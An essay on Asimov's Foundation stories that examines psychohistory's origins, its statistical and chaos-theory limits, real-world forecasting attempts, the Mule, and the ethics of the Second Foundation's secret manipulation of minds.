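# Psychohistory and the Seldon Plan: steering humanity in Isaac Asimov's Foundation stories

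## How psychohistory is supposed to predict human history

Psychohistory is an imaginary science in Isaac Asimov's Foundation stories. Its inventor, the mathematician Hari Seldon, uses it to calculate how very large populations will behave over centuries, but he does not claim that it can forecast what one person will do. Some historians use the same word for the study of psychological motives in history, which SF Encyclopedia's *Psychohistory* distinguishes from Asimov's science.

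Asimov wrote the series in two stretches, thirty years apart. The magazine *Astounding Science Fiction* ran eight stories between May 1942 and January 1950, which a small firm, Gnome Press, issued as three books: *Foundation* (1951), *Foundation and Empire* (1952) and *Second Foundation* (1953). The first book opens with a ninth story, "The Psychohistorians." Asimov recalled in *The Story Behind the "Foundation"* (1986) that he wrote it last, because his publisher felt that the series began too abruptly. The fullest early account of psychohistory therefore dates from about ten years after the idea. The trilogy won a Hugo Award for best all-time series in 1966, but Asimov added nothing to it until 1981, when Doubleday offered him an advance of $50,000 instead of his usual $3,000 or so. *Foundation's Edge* (1982) and *Foundation and Earth* (1986) continued the story, and *Prelude to Foundation*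 (1988) and the posthumous *Forward the Foundation* (1993) went back to Seldon's life.

The opening chapter of *Foundation* describes a Galactic Empire that is about 12,000 years old and rules nearly twenty-five million inhabited planets from Trantor. Seldon calculates that it will fall and that a dark age, the Interregnum, will follow for 30,000 years. He cannot prevent the fall, but he believes he can cut the Interregnum to 1,000 years by placing two small colonies, the First Foundation and the Second Foundation, where historical forces will affect them in the right way. This thousand-year course is the Seldon Plan, and every part of it depends on the prediction being right.

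### Where the idea came from

On August 1, 1941, Asimov, a 21-year-old graduate student in chemistry at Columbia University, was on his way to see John W. Campbell, the editor of *Astounding*, with no story to offer him. He opened a collection of Gilbert and Sullivan plays at random and saw a picture of the Fairy Queen in *Iolanthe* at the feet of a soldier. The soldier made him think of military empires, then of Rome, and then of a galactic Roman Empire. He had read Edward Gibbon's *The History of the Decline and Fall of the Roman Empire* twice. Within an hour he and Campbell had sketched a long series about the period between two galactic empires, along with the science that would explain it, psychohistory, which Asimov says they "thrashed out" together.

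Asimov explained the scientific origin of psychohistory in a 1976 conversation that Ingersoll published as *A Conversation with Isaac Asimov* (1987) in the journal *Science Fiction Studies*. There he called psychohistory "something I made up myself" and did not mention Campbell. He had been taking physical chemistry when he began the stories. Nobody can predict where one molecule of a gas will go next, yet the gas laws relate the pressure, volume and temperature of the whole gas very accurately. Pressure comes from an enormous number of impacts on the walls of the container, and although each impact is a matter of chance, the total hardly varies. Asimov reasoned that a galactic empire would contain quintillions of people, so perhaps its societies would be as predictable as a gas even if its citizens were as erratic as molecules. This gave him a reason why someone could know in advance the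 plot he had taken from Rome.

Some critics trace psychohistory to Marx rather than to physics. Charles Elkins, in *Isaac Asimov's FOUNDATION Novels* (1976), argues that the stories rest on a crude, mechanical version of Marx's theory of history that circulated among American radicals in the 1930s. In 1996, three novelists whom Asimov's estate had engaged to continue the series discussed it at a panel, printed as Bear, Benford and Brin's *Building on Isaac Asimov's Foundation* (1997). Carl Freedman, speaking from the audience, called psychohistory a blend of Marx and Freud, whose ideas Asimov knew only very indirectly. David Brin disagreed and saw only the statistical mechanics of a gas. Asimov's own account supports Brin's view, though Asimov may have absorbed the assumptions of his time without citing them.

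Asimov did not offer the idea as his own view of history. When asked in a 1976 interview whether he thought the laws of history were as inexorable as those of physics, he answered, "Well, I wanted them to be for this particular story." He added that he could easily write another story in which they were not inexorable at all.

### The conditions

The early stories attach three conditions to psychohistory. Two appear in an extract from the fictional *Encyclopedia Galactica* that heads chapter 4 of "The Psychohistorians." It defines psychohistory as the branch of mathematics that deals with the reactions of large human groups to "fixed social and economic stimuli", and requires the group to be "sufficiently large for valid statistical treatment." The prologue to *Second Foundation* makes this a matter of degree: "The larger the mob, the greater the accuracy that could be achieved."

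The extract also requires that the people be unaware of the analysis, so that their reactions are, in the words that SF Encyclopedia quotes, "truly random." The reason lies in the averaging. As long as nobody knows the forecast, one person's caution offsets another's rashness. Once a whole population has heard that a war is coming, millions of people may change their behavior at the same moment and in the same direction, and then nothing offsets anything. (Whether the Plan really needs this secrecy is disputed.)

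The remaining condition, which appears in Part II of *Foundation and Empire*, is that human reactions to a given stimulus must stay the same. Seldon's equations describe how people have responded to hunger, trade or conquest, so they can predict the future only if people keep responding the same way. Elkins considers this the great weakness of the books, because faster-than-light travel, atomic power and even mind control do not change human motives in them. Asimov conceded in 1976 that the trilogy shows some development in science but none in human behavior. Much later he added another condition, that humans are the only intelligence involved.

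### What large numbers can and cannot do

Brin summarized the central claim at the 1996 panel by saying that free will cancels out when one averages over enough people. The claim is partly true, and a small calculation shows which part. The numbers below are illustrative and don't come from the novels.

Suppose a quintillion (10<sup>18</sup>) people each face a yes-or-no choice, such as whether to support a rebellion, and each says yes with probability 0.5, independently of the others. The expected share of yes answers is one half. The standard deviation, which measures how far the actual share typically strays from the expected one, is √(0.5 × 0.5 / N) for N people, or 5 × 10<sup>-10</sup> for a quintillion. The number of yes answers would typically differ from half the population by around 500 million, but that is half a billionth of the population. The share is therefore almost certain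 to be very close to one half, even though nobody can predict any single answer better than a coin toss.

Now let the choices be very slightly linked. Give any two people a correlation of 0.01, which means that two strangers agree 50.5 percent of the time instead of 50. With a correlation of ρ between every pair, the variance of the share (the square of the standard deviation) becomes:

0.25 × [1/N + ρ × (1 − 1/N)]

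As the population grows, the 1/N terms approach zero but ρ does not change, so the variance approaches 0.25 × 0.01 = 0.0025 and the standard deviation approaches 0.05.

| Number of people | Standard deviation if independent | Standard deviation with correlation 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.071 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.050 |
| 8 billion | 0.0000056 | 0.050 |
| 1 quintillion | 0.0000000005 | 0.050 |

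A quintillion slightly linked people are only as predictable as a hundred independent ones, so the share who support the rebellion can easily land anywhere between 40 and 60 percent. A thousand-year plan can't rest on a prediction that leaves open whether the rebellion has a majority. The table also weakens the argument that psychohistory needs a whole galaxy of people. Earth's population would already be ample if people chose independently, and if they don't, adding twenty-five million planets doesn't improve the prediction.

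In chapter 11 of *Foundation and Empire*, a character named Bayta says that the laws of history are as absolute as those of physics, and are wrong more often only because history has fewer people to average over than physics has atoms. She is wrong about the cause of the errors, although she is right that there are fewer people than atoms. A cubic centimeter of air alone holds more than twenty quintillion molecules.

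Gas molecules constantly collide and influence one another, but in an ordinary gas the effect of a collision is lost within a short distance, so molecules on opposite sides of a jar are practically independent. People, however, copy one another, obey the same rulers, and can all hear the same news on the same day, so they can change their minds together. Asimov's Empire is an extreme case. Seldon's young colleague Gaal Dornick grows up on a remote world, but even there he has watched broadcasts of an Imperial coronation, and the narrator remarks that no place in the galaxy was cut off from civilization at that time.

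Dahiya's *Mind the Gaps* (2026) describes a similar real failure from the 1936 American presidential election. The magazine *Literary Digest* collected 2.4 million mock ballots and predicted that Alf Landon would win. George Gallup questioned 50,000 people and correctly predicted a win for Franklin Roosevelt. The *Digest* had drawn its names from telephone and automobile registries, which overrepresented well-off people and Republicans. Large samples cancel only errors that point in different directions, so collecting more ballots from the same lists could not correct this bias.

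Seldon could reply that a correlation does no harm if the forecaster knows its cause. If people agree because bread has become expensive, and Seldon's equations include the price of bread, then whatever remains unexplained may well be independent from person to person, and averaging works again. This is presumably the purpose of the "fixed" stimuli in the definition. It is hard to achieve, though, because the equations must include every influence that reaches a large part of the galaxy at once, including rumors, fashions, new religions and persuasive leaders, and some of those begin with one person.

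### Odds on a single person

Seldon does not always keep to his own rule about individuals. In chapter 4 of Part I of *Foundation*, he tells Gaal there is a 1.7 percent probability that the government will execute him, and he includes the known probability of an emperor's assassination in his estimate of the Empire's future.

The assassination figure is defensible because an empire with 12,000 years of history has had plenty of emperors, and Seldon could count how many were murdered. Insurers likewise quote odds on single lives by treating each person as a member of a class, a practice that Dahiya traces to John Graunt, who in 1662 found steady rates in London's records of deaths. But Seldon has no earlier trials of psychohistorians to count, and the verdict in his own trial lies largely with one man, Chief Commissioner Linge Chen. A figure of "1.7 percent" implies a knowledge of Chen's mind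 that psychohistory is not supposed to provide. Forecasts of individuals remain poor even with a great deal of data. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites 19 studies in which researchers built "digital twins," language models that answer as particular real people based on detailed records about them. The twins' answers correlated with those of the actual people at only about 0.2, where 1 would be a perfect match.

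### Chaos and new knowledge

Even if Seldon could measure the present state of the galaxy almost perfectly, he would still have to project it forward. Gregory Benford, a physicist and one of the three novelists on the 1996 panel, thought the gas model's main defect lay in this step. "We have chaos theory now; Asimov didn't," he said. In a chaotic system, the parts interact so that tiny initial differences grow into large ones. Such a system can obey exact laws and still be unpredictable in practice, as the weather is beyond a few days.

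Suppose that a small error in Seldon's picture of society doubles every ten years, which is another invented number. Suppose also that he starts with an error of only 5 × 10<sup>-10</sup>, the figure for a quintillion independent people. After 31 doublings, or 310 years, the error is as large as the quantity he wants to predict. Measuring a thousand times more accurately extends the forecast by about a century. To predict a full thousand years ahead, he would need to know the present to about one part in 10<sup>30</sup>.

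Chaotic systems are still partly predictable. The population scientist Peter Turchin, who builds mathematical models of history, argues in *Psychohistory and Cliodynamics* that a chaotic system disturbed by chance events still stays within a characteristic range of behavior. If a peak of unrest is coming, individuals can delay it or lower it a little, but some sort of peak will come. Chaos does rule out precise forecasts made decades ahead, which are the kind Seldon makes. A sociologist in the audience in 1996 compared Seldon to a meteorologist who leaves a time capsule announcing record snow in New York on a particular day in 2050.

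Asimov came to share the objection. In *Isaac Asimov on His Hopes for the Future (Part Two)*, a 1988 interview with the broadcaster Bill Moyers, he said that we cannot see far into human history because it is "a chaotic thing" in which small changes have big results. He said stars and galaxies were simple enough to forecast much further ahead. In *Prelude to Foundation*, published that same year, the young Seldon tells the emperor he has proved that a suitable starting point and suitable assumptions would suppress the chaos. Asimov leaves the assumptions to the reader's imagination, which is fair enough in a novel, but the problem remains unsolved in the books.

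The philosopher Karl Popper raised a difficulty that would remain even without chaos. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history. No scientific method can predict that growth, because anyone who could state tomorrow's discovery today would already have made it. Therefore, no one can predict history, at least so far as it depends on what people will come to know. Popper still allowed for some social forecasts, such as an economist's prediction of what will happen under given conditions.

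Asimov's setting weakens this objection somewhat. The Empire has stagnated for so long that discoveries hardly change it, so a forecaster has little new knowledge to worry about. Discovery matters more for the First Foundation, which owes its power over its neighbors to better technology, including devices that the Empire never built. Psychohistory is also itself a discovery that changes the fate of the galaxy. *Psychohistory*, an essay on the website Zompist, makes the related point that two individuals alter galactic history within about three centuries. They are Seldon and the Mule, a mutant conqueror whom Seldon did not foresee.

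### Real attempts

The closest thing to a working psychohistory is cliodynamics, the field of mathematical history that Turchin helped to found. In its best-known forecast, published in *Nature* in 2010, he predicted that political instability would grow in the United States and Western Europe over the following decade. He later described this as a forecast that political violence would peak within a few years of 2020. In 2020 he and Andrey Korotayev compared the prediction with records of unrest and found that riots and anti-government demonstrations had risen sharply in the United States, Britain and several other Western European countries. He got the direction right, but he was checking his own forecast, and one decade of unrest cannot show that his model identified the right causes. A newer approach simulates the population with language models. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict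 Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo and colleagues, 2026) describes Chiron, a model trained on human questionnaires, writing and experiments. On 15 social science studies kept out of its training, Chiron matched the direction of the human results 90.5 percent of the time, and it came much closer to their size than general-purpose models, which exaggerated them. But Chiron's simulated people don't interact, much like the molecules in Asimov's jar. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), Bin Tareaf let simulated people interact. In a game where players pay into a common fund over ten rounds, eight of eleven models matched human contributions in the first round, but none matched them at the end.

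## How the Seldon Plan steers events, and why the Mule breaks it

Seldon does nearly all of his steering before the First Foundation's history begins. In *The Foundation Trilogy*, he has no way to command anyone on Terminus after his death, so he has to choose starting conditions that will lead people pursuing their own interests to the outcome he wants.

### Choosing the starting position

Seldon needs about 100,000 people to settle at the edge of the galaxy, and he doubts that they would go willingly. In chapter 8 of Part I of *Foundation*, he tells Gaal that he deliberately alarmed the government with talk of the Empire's fall so that Linge Chen would exile him and his followers to the planet Terminus. They had already been preparing to leave for two and a half years. Seldon's group had studied Chen's temperament more closely than anyone had ever studied a single man. The Plan therefore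 begins with a forecast about one person, which Seldon could not have made by averaging over crowds.

Terminus is the only planet of an isolated star, and its surface rocks contain hardly any metal. The colonists must import iron, copper and aluminum, so they can't ignore their neighbors when the Empire loses control of the region. The shortage also makes them inventive. Near the end of *Foundation*, the trader Hober Mallow explains that the Empire had metal to spare and built gigantic nuclear generators, while the Foundation had to make its own the size of a thumb. The Foundation's traders build their commercial power on such devices.

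Seldon also chooses the colonists, sending physical scientists who keep nuclear power running while the surrounding worlds go back to coal and oil. He includes only one first-class psychologist, Bor Alurin, who knows about the scheme and teaches his pupils only the basics, so nobody on Terminus can work out the Plan. The colonists believe their task is to write a great encyclopedia. The project gives Seldon grounds for an imperial charter, attracts scholars, and occupies them for fifty years, by which time they can no longer turn back.

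### Salvor Hardin and the one way out

From then on, Seldon relies on "Seldon crises", in which pressures build until the First Foundation has only one workable course. A recorded image of Seldon appears in a room called the Time Vault on dates he chose in advance. In the first crisis, it appears while the danger is still growing, and Seldon declares the solution obvious without naming it. In the second, it appears after the crisis and confirms what the Foundation has done. Seldon explains that knowing the plan's details would give the colonists more freedom of action, which would add more variables than his science can handle.

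The first crisis comes fifty years after the settlement, in Part II of *Foundation*. The governor of nearby Anacreon declares himself king, which cuts Terminus off from its metal supplies. His envoy demands a military base and hints that Anacreon's nobles would like estates on Terminus. The encyclopedia's trustees, who run the planet, trust in the Emperor. Salvor Hardin, the mayor of Terminus City, has a logician analyze what a visiting imperial chancellor said over five days of talks. The logician removes the vague and meaningless statements and finds that the chancellor said nothing else.

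Hardin, meanwhile, has asked Anacreon's envoy whether Anacreon could supply plutonium for the Foundation's power plant. The envoy didn't realize that modern plants no longer run on plutonium, so Anacreon has evidently lost nuclear power, and its neighbors must have lost it too. Because Terminus still has it, none of the four local kingdoms can let another take the planet. Hardin's men seize power while the trustees sit in the Time Vault. Hardin lets Anacreon's troops land, then visits the other three kingdoms and warns them what will happen if Anacreon alone acquires nuclear technology. A month after the landing, they send Anacreon a joint ultimatum, and its soldiers leave within a week.

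Asimov uses the episode to suggest that Hardin's cleverness matters less than his situation. Terminus has no army and no help from the Empire, so it can survive only by exploiting its neighbors' fear of one another. In a later recording, Seldon credits the "Balance of Power" and doesn't mention Hardin. Hardin admits thirty years afterwards that he had not known where events were heading.

But even when a situation has only one good way out, people may not take it. The trustees were ready to give in, so the crisis would have ended differently if Hardin had failed to remove them. One of the three kingdoms could also have made a deal with Anacreon to share Terminus. The pressures that leave only one good course don't explain why the Foundation has a Hardin to take it. The merchant Sennett Forell notices this gap in chapter 2 of *Foundation and Empire* and guesses that Seldon's equations rely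 on a normal amount of initiative among the Foundation's people. A more relaxed colleague answers that the times make the man.

Hardin turns Seldon's remarks into a rule for the second crisis. He reasons that the crisis has not arrived as long as more than one course is open, so he must let matters drift. He lets them drift even when Anacreon demands that he repair an enormous warship for its navy. By then he has made nuclear technology the basis of a religion whose priests take their orders from Terminus. When Anacreon attacks, the priests shut down its cities and disable the ship.

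Hardin tries not to let his knowledge of the Plan affect his decisions, but he isn't sure he succeeds. He suspects that Seldon meant the foreign threat and the opposition at home to peak together. They peak several months apart, and he wonders whether he caused the delay by knowing too much. In his Zompist essay on psychohistory, Mark Rosenfelder points out that the prophecy still influences a politician who deliberately dulls his own instincts.

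### Bel Riose and the suspicious emperor

Hardin can be seen as the hero of his crises, but the crisis in Part I of *Foundation and Empire* is resolved without a hero. About two centuries after the founding, General Bel Riose, a gifted commander of what remains of the Empire, sets out to conquer the Foundation. He forces an old scholar, Ducem Barr, to advise him, and Barr tells him that he will lose whatever he does. Riose answers that he will set a "living will" against Seldon's "dead hand," and he starts winning. Barr and a Foundation trader, Lathan Devers, try to turn the emperor's secretary against Riose and then to bribe their way to the emperor, but fail at both. As they flee, they read in a newspaper that the emperor has recalled and arrested Riose anyway.

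In chapter 10, Barr explains why this had to happen. A weak general could not have beaten the Foundation. A strong general under a weak emperor would have gone after the throne instead, a much richer prize. Three-quarters of the emperors of the previous two centuries had started as rebel generals or viceroys. Only a strong general under a strong emperor would attack the Foundation, but an emperor stays strong by getting rid of subjects who become too successful, so each of Riose's victories brought his recall closer. When Forell asks what would happen if the emperor led the army himself, Barr replies that someone would start a civil war at home while he was away.

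On this account, neither Riose's choices nor the plots against him affect the outcome. He could have attacked earlier, later or with another strategy, and the emperor's fear of him would still have ended his campaign. This makes a better case for Seldon's method than Hardin's crisis does, because the outcome follows from how the Empire gets its rulers, not from anyone's ingenuity.

Even so, Barr's reasoning shows that the emperor will eventually turn on Riose, but not that he will do so before Riose reaches Terminus. An officer recalls in chapter 12 that the Foundation fought for more than a year and lost 500 ships and half a million men. Riose's name seems to come from Belisarius, a general of the Byzantine emperor Justinian. Rosenfelder notes that Justinian eventually dismissed Belisarius, but that Belisarius and his successor Narses still reconquered Italy, North Africa, Dalmatia and southern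 Spain. Barr concedes that he understood the outcome only afterwards and cannot prove that it was inevitable.

### The Mule

Asimov was reluctant to let the Plan fail. Reger reports in *Political Centralization in the Asimovian Canon* (2025) that Campbell insisted that it fail. The result was "The Mule" (1945), which became Asimov's favorite among the stories.

The story takes place about a century after Riose. The Foundation has become the strongest power in the galaxy and has acquired the old Empire's faults. A hereditary mayor, Indbur III, rules it, and the independent Traders on its outskirts are close to revolt. Everyone now knows about Seldon crises, and people have begun to plan around them. Indbur dismisses a report about a new conqueror, the Mule, because he thinks Seldon has guaranteed victory over warlords. Some Traders hope to provoke the Mule into attacking, since a crisis might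 force the mayor to compromise with them. They send a young couple, Toran and Bayta Darell, to the planet Kalgan, which the Mule has just taken without a battle. The couple leave with the Mule's runaway clown, Magnifico.

The clown is the Mule, a mutant who can sense and change other people's emotions. His disguise lets him travel unnoticed to the places he means to conquer. He turns some enemies into devoted followers, including Han Pritcher, the intelligence officer who had tried to warn Indbur. He can also spread despair through whole populations with the Visi-Sonor, an instrument that produces music and visions.

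As the Mule closes in on Terminus, the Foundation's leaders gather in the Time Vault. Seldon's image appears on schedule and describes a civil war between the Foundation and the Traders. That war had been coming, but the Mule's attack has made the two sides allies. Seldon doesn't mention the Mule. The power then fails, and Terminus falls to the Mule.

The Darells escape to Trantor with the clown Magnifico and the psychologist Ebling Mis, who searches the old imperial library for the location of the Second Foundation. The Mule wants the location too, and he drives Mis to work until Mis's health gives out. As he is dying, Mis announces that he has the answer, but Bayta shoots him before he can reveal it because she has just realized that Magnifico is the Mule. The Mule had never tampered with her emotions because she liked him without being made to, and he valued that. In a series about the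 unimportance of individuals, the outcome therefore depends on Bayta's kindness to Magnifico and her decision to shoot Mis.

Shortly before he dies, in chapter 25, Mis works out which of Seldon's assumptions has failed, and Bayta finds no flaw in his reasoning. Seldon assumed that no fundamental change, such as a revolutionary technology, would transform society, and that human reactions would stay constant. Mis sees no fundamental change, since the Mule's one new weapon was clumsy and the Foundation could counter it, so he concludes that the Mule violates the second assumption. Equations based on past behavior may predict that a rich, well-armed planet will resist an invader, but they fail if the invader can make the planet's people despair. The errors don't cancel out, because the Mule pushes everyone in the same direction.

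The same power protects the Mule from Riose's fate. Riose fell because a strong emperor has good reason to fear a successful general. The Mule created Pritcher's loyalty himself, so he doesn't need to fear him.

### Was the Mule just bad luck?

A defender of psychohistory could say that no theory should have to predict a freak like the Mule. Asimov never gives the odds of such a birth, so the numbers below are only an illustration.

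Suppose one birth in a quintillion produces someone with the Mule's powers, the galaxy has a quintillion people, and new births replace the whole population four times in 300 years. That gives four quintillion births and an expected four Mules. If such births are independent, the chance of having none is e<sup>−4</sup>, or about 2 percent, and the chance of having only one is about 7 percent.

The result depends heavily on the assumed rarity:

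| Births per Mule | Expected number in 300 years | Chance of none in 300 years | Chance of none in 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 quintillion | 4 | 2% | less than 0.001% |
| 10 quintillion | 0.4 | 67% | 26% |
| 100 quintillion | 0.04 | 96% | 88% |
| 1,000 quintillion | 0.004 | 99.6% | 99% |

The excuse works if Mules are rare enough, but Seldon could not have known that they were. At the same birth rate, the Empire's 12,000 years would cover only about 160 quintillion births. If one birth in 100 quintillion produced a Mule, there would be a 20 percent chance that none had appeared in that time. So even if no Mule had ever appeared, Seldon could not have concluded that he was safe for another thousand years.

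A bigger galaxy would not help. Multiplying the population by 100 makes an average of independent choices ten times steadier, but it also produces a hundred times as many one-in-a-quintillion people. Seldon needs huge numbers for his statistics, and huge numbers make a Mule likely. (*Foundation's Edge* later gives the Mule a different origin, so this calculation applies only to the original trilogy.)

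### Seldon as another Mule

Rosenfelder counts Seldon himself as a second Mule. He imagines another psychohistorian living a thousand years earlier. This psychohistorian's forecast is badly wrong if he fails to foresee the invention of psychohistory, but if he does foresee it, he can predict nothing beyond that point, because the theory can't handle a society that contains psychohistorians. Some readers answer that somebody else would soon have invented psychohistory if Seldon hadn't. Rosenfelder replies that a rival would then appear about a generation after Seldon, so Seldon could predict only thirty years ahead.

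This doesn't quite refute Seldon's forecast, because he predicted 30,000 years only if nobody intervened. But his success shows that one person in the right position can change the course of history, and the Plan depends on nobody else doing so for a thousand years.

Rosenfelder also doubts that psychohistory caused the Foundation's early victories. He observes that the first book would work just as well without any mention of it, because Hardin wins through ordinary politics and was already planning his coup. Psychohistory does visibly convince the Foundation's people, and eventually their enemies, that the Foundation can't lose. That belief would help the Foundation even if Seldon's mathematics were worthless. Rosenfelder suggests that Seldon was a shrewd political thinker who presented his own judgment as mathematics so that his followers wouldn't second-guess it. He admits that this reinterprets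 the books.

The novels offer some support for the idea. Riose finds ordinary people in Foundation territory calmly expecting to rule the galaxy, and Bayta is sure that no general would dare attack after what happened to Riose. But belief can't explain the first crisis, because the colonists learned of the Plan only on the day Hardin took power. It also can't explain how Seldon's second recording correctly described Hardin's use of religion, unless the Second Foundation staged the recordings, as Rosenfelder proposes. The Foundation's leaders also had complete faith in Seldon when the Mule attacked, and they still lost.

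The best reply to Rosenfelder is that Seldon never relied on prediction alone. He tells Gaal in Part I of *Foundation* that his successors will "instigate the revolt on Anacreon," so even the first crisis needed deliberate intervention. He set up the Second Foundation at the same time as the First, and he mentions it in both recordings that Hardin hears. He also expected some risk of failure, which gave him good reason to provide for repairs. In the second recording, he puts the probability of no significant deviation from the Plan in its first eighty years at 98.4 percent. If every later stretch of eighty years were equally safe, the chance of getting through the whole thousand would be 0.984<sup>12.5</sup>, or about 82 percent. Seldon also warned that many later crises would be more complicated, so the true figure would presumably be lower.

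Repairs also make the forecasting much easier, because small errors can be corrected before they grow over centuries. Even a Mule need not be fatal to the Plan if somebody can stop him, as the Second Foundation eventually does. Rosenfelder answers that stopping him would be direct action, not a success for psychohistory. He is right. The laws of mass behavior are no longer enough, and the outcome depends on a small group of people who know the intended course of history and can intervene when events depart from it.

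## The Second Foundation and the ethics of guiding people in secret

The people who repair the Plan first appear as characters in *Second Foundation* (1953), the last book of the trilogy. Asimov hides their location until the final chapter, which places them on Trantor, the ruined imperial capital. Seldon had said his two colonies stood at opposite ends of the galaxy, so searchers measured distances from Terminus. But Seldon was a social scientist, and by the opposite end he meant the old center of wealth and power, the place least like Terminus.

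The Second Foundation's leaders are called Speakers, and the First Speaker's title means only that he talks first at meetings. In chapter 8 he shows a student the Prime Radiant, a black cube that projects the Plan's equations onto the walls, and warns him that the Plan is "neither complete nor correct." For nearly four centuries the Speakers have compared it with events and added corrections in red. The First Speaker's own correction concerns a power struggle about four hundred years ahead. He found a 12.64 percent chance that the rivals would compromise, which would lead to worse civil wars later, and he worked out how to prevent it.

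The student's homework shows how the Speakers treat a departure from the Plan. He receives a stretch of real history, the Mule's career, which was less than 1 percent likely according to the equations. He must estimate how long the Plan can survive this departure, what will happen if nobody intervenes, and how to bring events back on course.

The Speakers influence events by adjusting people's minds. They learned through training what the Mule could do from birth. They need to see the person they are altering, and they concentrate on influential people. In one year they dulled the initiative of six of the Mule's best men but left their loyalty intact so that he would be slow to notice. Decades later, a First Foundation scientist named Kleise found signs of tampering in almost one in a thousand of the officials, intellectuals and business leaders whose brain waves he studied.

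### The Mule and Tazenda

Five years after conquering the First Foundation, the Mule is still hunting for the Second. The Speakers can't reach him in his capital on Kalgan, so they lure him out. They spend three years making two poor worlds, Tazenda and Rossem, look like their headquarters, and they plant an agent named Bail Channis at his court. Channis has volunteered to let them alter his memory, so when the Mule forces the location from his mind, Channis believes that the Second Foundation is on Rossem.

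By then the Mule's fleet has destroyed Tazenda. The First Speaker arrives on Rossem and tells the Mule that Rossem, like Tazenda, is a decoy, and that Second Foundation agents are on their way to Kalgan to turn his empire against him. The Mule despairs, which opens his mind for a moment, and the First Speaker changes it. The Mule forgets about the Second Foundation, keeps his empire and his powers, and rules peacefully for the few years he has left.

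This is a gentle way to stop a conqueror, but millions died on Tazenda, a world that the Speakers had chosen as bait. In chapter 6 the First Speaker admits that he foresaw the attack. His people evacuated as many inhabitants as they could, and he says that the alternative was far greater destruction across the galaxy over centuries. Amazing Stories' *The Foundation Trilogy Reread* grants that he may well be right but finds the Speakers' certainty "sickening," and suggests that they could have assassinated the Mule instead. According to the First Speaker, they could not have, because nothing they had could harm him on Kalgan. Still, the people of Tazenda had not agreed to the danger, unlike Channis, who agreed to risk his mind.

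### Arkady Darell and the fifty

Defeating the Mule exposed the Second Foundation. Roughly half a century after his rise, the Speakers put the Plan's chance of success at 21.4 percent. In chapter 10, a student explains the danger to the First Speaker. Most people in the First Foundation now expect hidden guardians to rescue them, so they have stopped making an effort. A minority resent the guardians and want to fight them. Some may also take up psychology, which the First Speaker says has already happened. To fix this, he plans to convince the First Foundation that it has destroyed the Second.

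The scheme begins when Arkady Darell, Bayta's granddaughter, is born on Trantor and the Speakers immediately adjust her mind. They need a newborn because removing an existing feeling leaves a flat stretch in the brain waves, called a Tamper Plateau, and a newborn has no such feeling to remove. Fourteen years later Arkady becomes sure that the Second Foundation is on Terminus. She gets word to her father, the brain scientist Toran Darell, with the help of Preem Palver, a friendly farmer from Trantor who is secretly the First Speaker.

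Darell has invented a device that produces "Mind Static," which is agonizing to anyone with the Second Foundation's training. It exposes his young colleague Pelleas Anthor as an agent, and Anthor confesses that there are about fifty agents, nearly all on Terminus. The First Foundation rounds them up and believes it has won. All fifty knew in advance that they faced death or life in prison. The Speakers had calculated that a smaller number would not be convincing, and that seventy-five would have been safer.

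The Speakers also wanted the First Foundation to win a war before it lost its supposed protectors, because it might otherwise panic. Anthor says they made sure Kalgan declared one, although Palver thinks Kalgan's ruler would have attacked anyway. Darell's maid, Poli, whose uncle died in an earlier war with Kalgan, complains in chapter 14 that a plan with so much killing in it must be wicked. She thinks the Second Foundation could stop the fighting now, and doesn't know that it helped to start the war.

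Palver says that Arkady is "all the better" for what the Speakers did to her, because it gave her a precocious and intelligent personality. Perhaps she is, but they gave her that personality because they needed a girl who would stow away on a spaceship and whom her father would believe. She will never know what they did, so she can't say whether she minds.

Darell does become suspicious. He asks himself how a man can know that he is not a puppet, then tests his daughter's brain and celebrates when the result is normal. The Speakers had seen about a 30 percent chance that he would suspect her, and they had chosen a newborn so that the test would find nothing. Darell reasons carefully from the best evidence he can get and still reaches the conclusion they prepared for him. It is also unclear whether his mother, Bayta, acted freely when she shot Ebling Mis. The First Speaker of the Mule's time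 regarded the shooting as largely a matter of chance, but Palver claims that the Second Foundation arranged it.

### What the secrecy is for

The argument for all this is that cutting the Interregnum from 30,000 years to 1,000 spares the galaxy 29,000 years of misery. If those are the only two outcomes, each percentage point added to the Plan's chance of success adds an average of 290 years of peace for quadrillions of people. By this reasoning, the fifty agents and the dead of Tazenda count for almost nothing in comparison.

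Sparing the galaxy 29,000 years of barbarism could excuse nearly anything, but the Speakers can't count all of those years in favor of their Plan. In chapter 8 the student says that several different empires could arise between 900 and 1,700 years after the Plan began, but that only one of them would fulfill it. Even the latest of these would spare the galaxy 28,300 years. The Speakers are holding out for an empire in which the First Foundation provides political unity and they provide "a ready-made ruling class." Saving 29,000 years may justify helping some empire to form, but it does little to justify insisting on this one.

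The student's reason is that humanity has learned to control nature but has left control of itself to chance, so no society has ever been very stable. Only a few people, he says, have the talent to lead a civilization based on mental science. If they took power now, they would have to crush everyone else to keep it, which he considers repugnant. The Plan is meant to prepare people for such leadership first. This is better than conquest, but if the future rulers can alter minds and arrange wars, the public's eventual acceptance of them proves very little.

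Jason Bourget (2018) takes a kinder view of the Second Foundation in *Not a portion of the Galaxy must be denied him*, connecting it with Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal, which Asimov admired, and with John Stuart Mill's principle that society may restrain people whose conduct harms others. The principle fits the Mule, who recognizes no limit on what he may do to anyone, but not Arkady, who had harmed nobody when the Speakers altered her. The comparison with Roosevelt also leaves out that he described his program in public and that voters could have removed him in 1936.

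Darell objects to being managed at all. In chapter 14 he thinks of the Second Foundation as an enemy that takes away his dignity by deciding his future for him. Charles Elkins makes this objection political in *Isaac Asimov's FOUNDATION Novels*, arguing that ordinary people in the trilogy are only the objects of history, while a "techno-bureaucratic elite" makes it. He compares the Speakers to the Council of Newton, a body of scientists and artists that the French utopian Henri de Saint-Simon wanted to put in charge of human affairs. The narrator of chapter 8 gives Elkins some good evidence by describing the First Speaker's task as forcing "stubborn and stupid human beings" back onto the path.

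Elkins contrasts this with Marx, who thought people could learn the laws of their own history and use that knowledge to change it. On this view, a law that only the rulers understand is a form of slavery for everyone else. Elkins also believes Asimov shared the First Speaker's ideal, but this is harder to establish. Law & Liberty's *Foundation's Dark Future* likewise accuses Asimov of teaching readers to think like benevolent manipulators. Asimov gives Palver the last word, but he also has Darell and Poli raise objections that Palver never answers.

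### Can a forecast survive publication?

Elkins's alternative is a public that knows the laws of its own history. The student justifies secrecy by saying that psychohistory stops working as soon as people hear its results. If that is true, Elkins's alternative is impossible.

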